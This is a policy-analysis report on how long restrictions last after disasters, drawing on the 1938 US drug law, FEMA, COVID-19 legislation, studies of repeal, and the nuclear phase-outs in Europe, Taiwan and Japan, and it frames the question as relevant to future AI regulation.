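# Durability of Restraint after Technological Disasters, from Chernobyl to COVID-19

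## What counts as restraint after a disaster, and when has it lasted?

Governments often respond to a disaster by restricting the activity behind it. After reactor accidents, air crashes, bank failures, chemical leaks, terrorist attacks and epidemics, legislatures have passed laws, created agencies and banned some practices, and companies have made promises of their own. In this report, restraint means any rule, agency, ban, treaty or industry commitment that limits how people use a technology or carry on an activity. Its durability is how long it keeps practical force, which may be much shorter than its time on the statute book. Some restraints have kept their force for most of a century, while others have lost it within a few years. Durability has recently become a question for artificial intelligence, because people who work on it disagree about whether a serious AI incident would lead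 to lasting rules or to a short period of alarm.

### Limits, conditions and emergency powers

A limit on use stops or caps an activity, as when Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. A condition on use lets an activity continue if its operators meet safety requirements. An emergency power is authority that a government gives itself in a crisis, such as the power to order people to stay at home, which many governments used against COVID-19 in 2020.

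American drug law is the classic example of a condition on use, and it began with a poisoning. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how, in 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally found in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because no law required it to, and more than 100 people in 15 states died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, could legally seize the product only because it was labelled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. In 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Medicines stayed on sale, but manufacturers now had to show that a new one was safe before selling it.

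What it means for a regulation to last depends on whether it limits an activity or sets conditions on it. A limit on use has lasted if the activity is still absent or under its cap, and if somebody would otherwise carry it on. A ban on building something that no company wants to build restrains nobody, even if it stays on the books. A condition on use allows the activity to continue, so it has lasted if it still changes what companies do. Evidence of this includes inspectors still visiting and the regulator still turning down applications. Conditions are also especially exposed to drift, the loss of force that occurs when a rule stays the same while the activity it governs changes.

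Emergency powers mostly restrain the public, and governments usually announce them as temporary. A stay-at-home order that ends with the epidemic has served its purpose, so its expiry should not count as a failure. Durability depends on whether the government could still issue such an order, or whether legislators or courts have since narrowed its power to do so. With surveillance powers, the worry is that they will outlast the danger, so describing a power as durable does not imply approval.

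### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

Restraint *lasted* if it kept its force, *grew* if governments extended it, *faded* if it gradually lost force, and was *reversed* if a legislature, court or agency formally undid it. Each verdict needs a date, because a rule that has lasted twenty years can still be weakened or undone later.

The legal text plainly shows reversals and most extensions, but it is a poor guide to fading, because exemptions can leave the main rule unchanged while most of the activity moves outside it. Budgets and staff numbers need to be compared with the amount of activity the agency supervises. Enforcement records (inspections, refusals, fines) show whether officials use their powers. The behaviour of those regulated is the closest measure of a restraint's practical force, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a company may keep up a safety practice to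 satisfy its insurer or protect its reputation long after the regulator has stopped checking.

The 1938 drug law is still in force, and Congress strengthened it in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine in 1981, called the law the basis of FDA regulation. She gives it generous credit for sparing the United States the thalidomide disaster, but the evidence that the law lasted and was extended does not depend on her opinion of it.

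American disaster policy offers examples of both fading and reversal. They concern government programmes more than limits on a technology, but the signs are the same. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes how federal support faded for hazard mitigation, meaning measures such as building codes and land-use planning that reduce damage from future disasters. The Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 stayed in force under President George W. Bush and grants continued, but Congress appropriated less money, made local governments compete for it and raised the share they had to pay themselves. The statute alone would not have shown this fading. Reversal was easier to see in legislation. The Homeland Security Act took preparedness functions away from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after the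 attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2006 law returned them after Hurricane Katrina.

### How a disaster becomes a rule

Harm alone does not produce a law. The usual starting point for explaining what else it takes is a 1984 book by John Kingdon, an American political scientist, whose model DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out before testing part of it. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams:

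- The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them through indicators (statistics such as case counts), through feedback on existing programmes, and through crises.
- The policy stream holds the solutions that people are proposing.
- The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

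When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which advocates have a real chance of getting a proposal adopted. A crisis can transform the problem stream overnight without changing the other two. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically, but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem.

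The drug law fits the model closely. By 1937 most experts agreed that the food and drug law of 1906 was obsolete, and the parties had settled most of their quarrels about a replacement, but the bill was stuck in Congress until the poisonings provided the push to pass it. The model also fits school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly reach the political agenda without producing the same result. DeLeo and colleagues observe that they seldom lead to policy change because the subject is so divisive that each camp floods the debate with its own account of the problem and tries to crowd out the others. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon's model is meant for this kind of ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

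Kingdon was vague about which crises count as focusing events. Birkland made the idea precise enough for researchers to measure. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. He calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract, and many disasters attract little.

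Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The sharpest contrast was between two American accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 did visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had effects that people could not see, and the debate over nuclear power was already polarised. Birkland found less concrete results in that case. He studied the national political agenda, so his finding does not rule out changes that a regulator or an industry makes without a new statute.

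The political effect of a spill or an earthquake also depends on who is organised to use it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that groups' efforts to expand or contain an issue after a disaster varied with the type of event and the make-up of the policy community, the groups and officials who routinely deal with the subject.

### A new law is not proof of a lesson

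In his second book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from disasters. He compared aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and distinguished changes in how society understands the problem from changes in laws and regulations and changes in political alliances. He argued that awareness turns into policy only if the media pay attention, a large part of the public is concerned, advocacy groups exist for the issue, and somebody has workable ideas ready.

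DeLeo and colleagues distinguish instrumental learning, in which policymakers assess whether their existing tools work, from social learning, in which they revise their view of the problem and its causes. A new law is not evidence of either, since many post-disaster laws only increase funding for existing programmes, without any assessment of whether those programmes worked.

Birkland's strongest illustration is FEMA, the emergency-management agency. The attacks of 2001 exposed failures in intelligence, immigration control and military planning, while the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon went reasonably well by comparison. But Congress put FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and left out the intelligence services, which were more at fault and had more political influence. Birkland blames the resulting preoccupation with terrorism for part of the poor response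 to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Although he is a committed critic of the reorganisation, he concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the better-run FEMA of the 1990s. It is harder to dispute that the changes Congress made did not match the failures.

Learning from a disaster doesn't always go together with lasting reform. A badly aimed reform may survive because an agency has developed to administer it, and a sound one may disappear once public attention fades.

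### Why a pandemic behaves differently

Most of this theory comes from studying events that last hours or days. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 met only part of Birkland's definition. It was harmful and relatively rare, but it did not strike one definable area and was not sudden like an earthquake. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and community spread in the United States appeared only in late February. DeLeo and colleagues also claim that American officials knew about the virus before the public did. This claim is weaker for the earliest days, because the *New York Times* reported the virus on 6 January, two days after the FDA had issued emergency testing protocols. It is better supported for the following weeks, because heavy coverage began only in February and March.

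The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and related them to the number of cases in each outbreak. COVID-19 still had by far the largest effect on both. They estimated that a standard rise in cases led to almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more newspaper stories. But they read the model's coefficients directly as percentages, which is a rough method for effects this large, so the ranking of outbreaks is more reliable than the figures.

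Congress enacted eleven COVID-related laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for treatment, testing, wages and loans, but none tried to prevent the next pandemic. The disaster was still under way, and legislators spent their time easing its effects. They did learn in small ways, such as by loosening the terms of a loan programme after small businesses complained.

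DeLeo and colleagues went on to sort crises by how fast the harm builds up and how long it continues.

| Course of the crisis | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Builds slowly, ends soon | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, as seen from Washington | Little attention and little policy |
| Builds slowly, lasts long | H5N1 avian influenza | Preparation in advance, such as new liability rules for vaccines |
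| Builds fast, ends soon | SARS in 2003; most natural disasters and terrorist attacks | A burst of attention, then limited adjustments |
| Builds fast, lasts long | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, filled largely with relief |

The scheme is a first sketch, drawn up from American evidence in the pandemic's first year. It puts terrorist attacks in the row where the researchers expect little learning, which fits poorly with the same paper's remark that the 2001 attacks brought significant changes to aviation security around the world. The idea of several windows is the most useful part for judging durability. A sudden accident gives reformers one good chance before most people lose interest, but a long crisis repeatedly reopens the question, and opponents of a measure can use a later window as easily as its supporters used an early one.

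### Famous cases and earlier trends

Scholars commonly believe that disasters cause regulation, but *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) criticised the scarcity of research on this claim. The belief looks secure partly because researchers tend to choose disasters that were followed by regulatory change. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, acknowledges selecting its cases this way to study how regulation changes after a crisis. But one of its chapters, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), lists mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises with perhaps no significant regulatory change, and the American acid rain programme of 1990 as a major change with no crisis before it. Studies of durability may also miss laws that ended quietly, because surviving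 laws are better known.

The remedy is to start with the disasters and count what came after. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues did this for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021). Governments had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities from 1 to 5 under a United Nations framework. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of the floods, storms and other hazards it suffered in the earlier period, measured against its own past. If disasters drive reform, the worst-hit countries should have improved most. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

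Self-assessed scores are weak evidence, an average over 22 activities can hide one important law, and findings about floods may not apply to reactor accidents. Even so, the result shifts the burden of proof to those who claim that disasters prompt countries to reduce risk. It also leaves a lot of variation to explain. Chile and Japan are both rich and were both hit hard by their own standards, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the sample and Japan almost none. In a statement from Uppsala University, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt said the political aftermath of disasters is what needs to be understood.

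The same data illustrate the other mistake, crediting a disaster with a trend that was already under way. Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported better policies in the later period. In any of them that had recently suffered a bad flood, a before-and-after comparison could make the flood look like the cause, although countries with milder years were improving too. Measuring the flood's effect requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that for a single country.

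Archival records sometimes show whether a law was already likely before a disaster. Senate committees held hearings on bills to replace the old drug law in 1933, 1934 and 1935, well before the elixir deaths. Some new statute was probably coming anyway, and Ballentine says only that the deaths hastened it. There is a stronger case that the deaths led to the section on new drugs, which Congress added to prevent a repetition. Still, even a law that seems likely can take many years to pass, as the fourteen years of deadlock before the Exxon Valdez spill show.

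Decline needs the same check. FEMA's troubles began before terrorism took over the agenda in September 2001. Birkland found that the Bush administration had already scrapped the agency's main community mitigation programme, and that progress on mitigation was slipping by the middle of that year.

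## How do laws lose their force after the crisis has passed?

Repeal is the most visible way to undo a law, but governments have less visible ones. In the United States, according to the political scientist Jordan Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, a president can rescind regulations or cut an agency's staff, and Congress can amend a law, withhold its funding or fail to renew it. Courts can void a law, and some laws weaken without any decision. This section covers these routes roughly from the most public to the least.

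- Repeal removes all or part of a law. Congress set a national speed limit during the oil crisis of the 1970s and repealed it in 1995.
- Court rulings can void a law or narrow it. As *Rights Enhancing & Rights Rescinding* recounts, a Supreme Court decision of 2013 left the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, unenforceable.
- Amendment changes a law's terms. In 2017 Congress kept the rule that Americans must carry health insurance, part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but cut the penalty for breaking it to $0.
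- Exemption takes some people or firms out of a law's reach. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted 412–0 to leave veterans out of the headcount that brings employers under the same act, an example from Ragusa's article in the Christian Science Monitor, *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*.
- Budget cuts take away the means of carrying out a law. The Republican Congress elected in 1994 defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, its own technology think tank, as Eric Patashnik recalls in Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020).
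- Weak enforcement leaves the text intact and unused. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has barred racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but officials failed to enforce it for generations.
- Drift needs no decision. A minimum wage fixed in dollars protects workers less each year as prices rise, although nobody has touched the law.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Ragusa calls the change to the insurance penalty an amendment, while Patashnik counts it as a repeal of the insurance requirement. The label affects any count of how often legislatures repeal laws, though it makes no difference to anyone deciding whether to buy insurance.

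### Attention falls while the costs remain

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public concern about a domestic problem rises suddenly, lasts a short time and then fades, usually before the problem is solved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, the problem exists but gets little public attention. In the second, the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people realise what real progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and by the fifth the problem is no longer a major public concern, though it still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began.

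Downs relied on his impressions of the environmental movement, not on measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) also points out that he did not make clear whether governments act before or after the public realises the cost. The order matters a great deal for durability. If a law passes during the enthusiasm, then by the time the enthusiasm ends there is a funded agency whose staff and clients have reasons to keep it going. If the public realises the cost first, the law may never pass.

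To test the cycle, Peters and Hogwood collected 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that they examined more closely, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, so attention fell but not to its old level. That average is less reliable than it looks, because education, one of the five, peaked in the last decade of their data, which leaves no later period to compare. Housing peaked in the 1940s and was no busier afterwards than before. A reorganisation may also either strengthen or weaken an agency, so the count measures official interest in a subject better than the force of any rule.

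People can pay less attention to an issue without changing their minds about it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of American polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the biggest, yet support for environmental protection had held up. Political scientists call an issue's prominence in people's minds its salience, as distinct from which side they take. After a disaster, salience usually falls before support does, and a majority may still favour a rule it no longer thinks about.

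The companies that pay for a safety rule keep thinking about it after most people have stopped. Mancur Olson, an economist, argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten companies $10 million a year each and is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public gains twice what the companies lose, but each company has good reason to spend a million dollars on lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write a letter to save $2. Right after a disaster, outrage can make up for this imbalance, because people act without calculating what they personally stand to gain, but the companies' costs continue after the outrage fades.

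Ragusa draws what seems to be the opposite conclusion from Olson's reasoning, using it to explain why laws last. His main examples are welfare programmes, which benefit an identifiable group at the expense of taxpayers in general. Repealing such a programme hurts people who will notice and fight back. Most restraints on technology instead concentrate the costs and spread the benefits, so his argument applies much less to them. It applies best to rules that benefit part of an industry. Patashnik gives the example of limits on methane emissions, which some oil and gas companies might support because their competitors would find them harder to meet.

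### How often does Congress repeal major laws?

Ragusa studied repeals of landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006 using event-history analysis, also called survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Its central measure is the hazard rate, which here is the chance that a law not yet repealed will be repealed in a given period. If Congress passes 100 laws and repeals 10 of them within two years, the hazard for that period is 10%. If it repeals 9 of the remaining 90 over the next two years, the hazard is still 10%, even though the number of repeals has fallen.

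In Ragusa's data, the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment, peaked in the fifth two-year Congress and then declined. He put the chance of repeal at 4% for laws about forty years old. If that is the risk in each Congress and it stayed constant, about a third of the laws still untouched at that age would be at least partly repealed over the following twenty years. But most of the repeals in his data were partial, and many removed only a tiny fraction of a law. The curve therefore shows the risk that Congress will formally remove some part of a law, which is much higher than the risk that the whole law will disappear.

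In the Christian Science Monitor, Ragusa suggested that the risk of repeal rises at first because flaws come to light as officials put a law into practice, and that after a decade groups with a stake in the law make it hard to change. His later work with Nathaniel Birkhead does not fit well with the first half of this explanation. For their book *Congress in Reverse* (2020), they identified 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012, up from the 89 in their earlier article, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. According to Ragusa, they found little evidence that legislators were trying to fix defective laws. In a Washington Monthly review, Patashnik describes the finding more mildly, saying that errors mattered somewhat but partisanship mattered more.

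The two researchers found that repeals cluster when a united party wins Congress after a long time out of power. Such a party has a backlog of laws it dislikes, and its members are willing to let their leaders push the repeals through. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa estimated that for the Republicans who took over in 1995, a standard increase in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal. For a majority that had held both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. This offers another reason for the ten-year rise, since a party that loses the fight over a law may need several elections to regain control.

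Even a determined majority finds repeal difficult. The drafter of a new law can adjust its terms and trade favours until enough legislators agree, but a repeal offers legislators little except a return to the old policy. Opponents also need to block a repeal at only one stage. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years as a reauthorisation, an amendment, an appropriation, a repeal or a new law, and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

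One exception to their account is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded health insurance for older Americans. Congress passed it in 1988 and repealed most of it a year later. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* presents the repeal as a case that does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions, and Democrats did control both chambers in both years. The act made older people themselves pay for the expansion, especially the better-off, so its opponents were numerous and organised.

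### Laws that only just passed

Survival rates don't measure how much difference it made to pass a law. A popular measure might survive for a century, but if it had failed, legislators might have passed it five years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem by tracing more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900 (the abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*).

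His method, a regression discontinuity design, works where a known threshold decides who receives a treatment. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) gives the example of US House elections, where a party that narrowly wins a seat can be compared with one that narrowly loses. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* treats the winner of a close House race as almost randomly chosen. A referendum with 50.5% support passes and one with 49.5% fails, but the two are probably similar in popularity and in the kind of state they come from, and bad weather on polling day might have switched the results. If narrow winners and losers then have different histories, the researcher can attribute the difference to the vote.

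Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed and narrowly failed in referendums, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. He estimated that passage raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Only referendums from the first quarter of the twentieth century are old enough to be included in the hundred-year comparison, so it relies on a smaller and older group than the others.

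In Freitas-Groff's data, many policies that had narrowly failed passed within the first few years or decades because their supporters tried again. After that, the share that had passed levelled off.

### Forgotten laws are hard to repeal and easy to weaken

Ragusa finds that a law's risk of repeal falls after ten years, which is surprising if companies keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence in his data to that declining attention itself. A referendum draws attention to an issue for a few months. Politicians and campaigners then move on, and the policy stays adopted or rejected because nobody reopens the matter.

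These findings are compatible with the fear of lobbying, because the ways of weakening a law require attention from different people. Repeal needs majorities in two chambers and usually the president's signature. Party leaders must spend scarce time on it, and they gain little if voters have forgotten the law. An exemption or a smaller inspection budget can pass with the attention of a committee and a few lobbyists, and drift needs nobody's attention. Low public attention therefore protects the text of a law but makes the law easier to weaken in practice. Bank regulation is the standard example, since banks keep pressing for looser rules between crises.

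Neither study would detect much of this weakening. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it was operative, and Ragusa counted formal repeals, so an inspection law with half its former inspectors would count as surviving in both datasets. The studies are good evidence that laws stay on the books, but they don't show how many of those laws have lost force.

The researchers also disagree about what protects a law. Ragusa and Patashnik emphasise policy feedback, in which people who benefit from a law organise to defend it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies in his sample built up their own support over time. When a subject returns to the news, a law with organised defenders could survive the attention, but one that had lasted only because everybody had forgotten it might not.

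### Why crisis laws may be different

Freitas-Groff found less persistence for measures that had received heavy news coverage before the election campaign, and for those that directly affected more people. Many laws passed after disasters would fall into both groups. But he used coverage and reach to gauge how much people cared about a subject outside the campaign, and some disasters involve subjects that attract little interest at other times. The chemistry of medicinal solvents was obscure before the elixir deaths of 1937 and became obscure again, so a lack of public interest may have protected the 1938 drug law. People argued about nuclear power both before and after Three Mile Island. On his account, restraint on subjects like nuclear power should be more exposed to reversal.

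Crisis laws also tend to pass by wide margins, as the coronavirus relief packages of 2020 did with support from both parties. A regression discontinuity measures effects only for close votes, and *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), a study of school-spending referendums, warns that even the sign of an effect may be different when the vote is decisive. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passage after a century was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because popular measures that fail are more likely to pass later. This is a reason to give the disaster less credit for the law, but not a reason to expect the law to be short-lived. Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that cross-party laws are safer than partisan ones with the same number of votes.

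Freitas-Groff, however, saw signs that policies persist less when legislators can bargain over their strength, as with taxes. Tax laws were also among the most likely to be repealed in Ragusa's model in LegBranch. Most safety rules can be adjusted this way, because a regulator can change an exposure limit or an inspection interval in small steps. Congress has also often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended, and those laws are probably the closest precedent in these data for emergency powers.

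Both researchers mostly studied measures that voters or legislators had enacted. But much of the restraint after a disaster comes from agency regulations and company promises, which a new administrator or chief executive can withdraw without asking voters or legislators.

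## Did nuclear accidents produce lasting limits on building reactors?

Many governments faced the same nuclear accidents and responded differently, which allows an unusually direct comparison. After Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power, Switzerland stopped planning new plants, and France kept most of its reactors running. Most of the countries that adopted limits have since lifted them. The United States, where the first of the famous accidents happened, never adopted a national limit.

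### American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

The collapse of reactor building in the United States began years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though people often attribute it to the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. The main causes were slower growth in demand and rising costs. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis, fast enough to double in ten years, but by only about 3% a year afterwards, so utilities had ordered far more plants than they needed. Interest rates were also rising, and reactors under construction were well over budget.

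AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) credits the Three Mile Island accident only with reinforcing safety regulation that was already tightening. The Option Space, a newsletter that has studied disasters as precedents for AI policy, gives the accident more weight, noting that US regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The long gap in approvals is a poor measure of restraint, since utilities had stopped applying. But they finished many of the plants they had already started, and the number of working US reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990.

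After the accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then demanded changes to plants, which probably pushed some struggling projects into cancellation. These were conditions on operating reactors, and no federal law banned building them. California did bar new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, but it passed that law in 1976, three years before the accident.

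### Sweden and Italy voted to stop, then changed their minds

Three Mile Island had a clearer legal effect in Sweden, where nuclear power was already a divisive issue. After a referendum in March 1980, parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010. In 1987, after Chernobyl, it outlawed even drawing up plans or cost estimates for a new reactor. Parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997, but the government still forced the closure of two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174–172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and from January 2024 it removed the remaining limits on their number and location. Six of Sweden's twelve commercial reactors still run. Besides the two at Barsebäck, four have closed, mainly because they were losing money.

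In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three nuclear questions, which concerned the state's power to choose sites, payments to host communities and the state utility's projects abroad. None of them proposed a ban, but large majorities on all three convinced politicians that the industry was finished, and the last of the country's four plants closed in 1990.

In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Electricity Forum's *Italian senate approves return of nuclear power* reported that the government had six months to choose sites for four large reactors, which the Italian utility ENEL and the French utility EDF planned to build. In June 2011, after the Fukushima accident, about 94% of those who voted in a referendum rejected the plan, less than two years after the law passed.

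The second Italian limit lasted until 23 September 2026, when the Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to another law for a return to nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law neither authorises a reactor nor chooses a site. It gives the government 12 months to write the rules under which companies could apply. In a June 2026 poll cited in The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*, 51% favoured restarting nuclear generation, but a majority opposed a plant near their homes. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, according to Boston 25 News' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*.

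### Germany closed its reactors during an energy crisis

Germany's phase-out began without a new accident. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as partners of Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats, and in June 2001 the coalition signed a phase-out deal with the reactor operators. A law of April 2002 banned new commercial plants and limited existing ones to a fixed amount of electricity, equivalent to about 32 years of operation. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of existing ones by an average of 12 years.

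The extension had been in force for three months before the Fukushima accident. Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline within days, and on 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted 513–79 to close all the others in stages by the end of 2022. Mondo's *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel*, a hostile commentary based on a book by two supporters of nuclear power, argues that Merkel's real motive was a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March. The election may well explain her haste in March, but it does not explain why such a large majority voted for the closures three months later.

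Germany lost most of its Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which put its nuclear phase-out law under severe pressure. The government brought coal plants back into service but kept the last three reactors running for only three and a half more months, until 15 April 2023. Patrick Graichen, a former state secretary who had opposed keeping them open, has since conceded that they could have supplied more electricity at fairly low cost, according to Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026).

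By late 2026 many German politicians regretted the nuclear phase-out, but none had managed to undo it. Newstream's *Jádro je mrtvé, ať žije jaderná fúze*, a Czech opinion piece, notes that Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, yet the parties have not agreed to restart even a few reactors. In June, former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was still technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Each year of dismantling makes that harder. New plants would require a change in the law, and ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in the economy ministry doubt that small reactors are ready for the market.

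Germany's phase-out never covered the whole nuclear industry. Urenco still enriches uranium there, and taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported in November that the federal government wanted to buy a stake in the company.

### Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan

Belgium's phase-out law of January 2003 also came long after Chernobyl and had more to do with Green parties being in government. It banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years. Parliament made exceptions for the three oldest reactors in 2013 and 2015, and in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to run the two newest until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, but the law had already had much of its effect, and five of the seven reactors had closed by the end of that year.

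Switzerland has tried both a temporary and a permanent limit. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new reactors. It expired in 2000, and in 2003 voters declined to renew it. After Fukushima the government planned a gradual exit from nuclear power, which 58% of voters approved in 2017. Since January 2018 the law has banned new reactors while letting existing ones run as long as they are safe.

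In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift that ban, but it remains in force in late 2026 because opponents have sought a referendum that could block the change. World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power* reported that the lower house first sent the bill back by 100 votes to 97 because nobody had said who would pay for a new plant. The house later approved it by 108 to 87. On 6 October opponents submitted what they said were more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum, which could take place on 28 February 2027 at the earliest, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss referendum against new nuclear power stations submitted in Bern*. The opponents' campaign still cites Chernobyl and Fukushima, along with the cost of new plants and the waste.

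In January 2017, Taiwan passed a law requiring all reactors to stop by 2025. Voters repealed the deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but the government, led by the anti-nuclear Democratic Progressive Party, kept closing reactors as their 40-year licences expired. The last one stopped in May 2025. A few days earlier, the legislature, where opposition parties had a majority, had changed the law to let the operator apply to renew old licences.

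A referendum that August on restarting the Maanshan plant won a majority of the votes cast but failed because turnout was too low. In September 2026 the regulator nevertheless approved a restart plan. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*, the state utility must carry out the plan and pass another review, and the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest. The legal bar is gone, but Taiwan still produces no nuclear power.

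### Japan kept its regulator and relaxed its age limit

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. All of them were offline by May 2012, and that September the government announced a goal of phasing out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. It lost an election three months later, and its successor abandoned the goal.

Two measures that Japan's parliament passed in June 2012 lasted longer. One created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced an agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The other limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years allowed.

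Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has kept much of its power. Since July 2013 its safety standards have applied to old reactors as well as new ones, so owners had to upgrade their plants before restarting them. By early 2026 they had restarted fewer than a third of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

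Parliament weakened the age limit in May 2023. It moved the limit into a law administered by the industry ministry and let owners exclude time spent offline for reasons such as safety reviews from a reactor's age. A reactor that started in 1985 and spent ten years offline for such reasons could now run until 2055 instead of 2045. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the new arrangement.

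Keeping the regulator did not conflict with restarting reactors and may have helped, because a restart is easier to defend in public when an independent authority has approved it. The age limit, by contrast, would eventually have closed every plant, whatever its condition.

### France kept building

France chose a large nuclear programme in 1974, after the oil crisis, and neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl stopped it. By the time of Chernobyl, nuclear power supplied well over half of French electricity, the state owned the utility that ran the reactors, and both major political camps supported the programme. Reactor orders slowed in the 1980s, mainly because France had more capacity than it needed.

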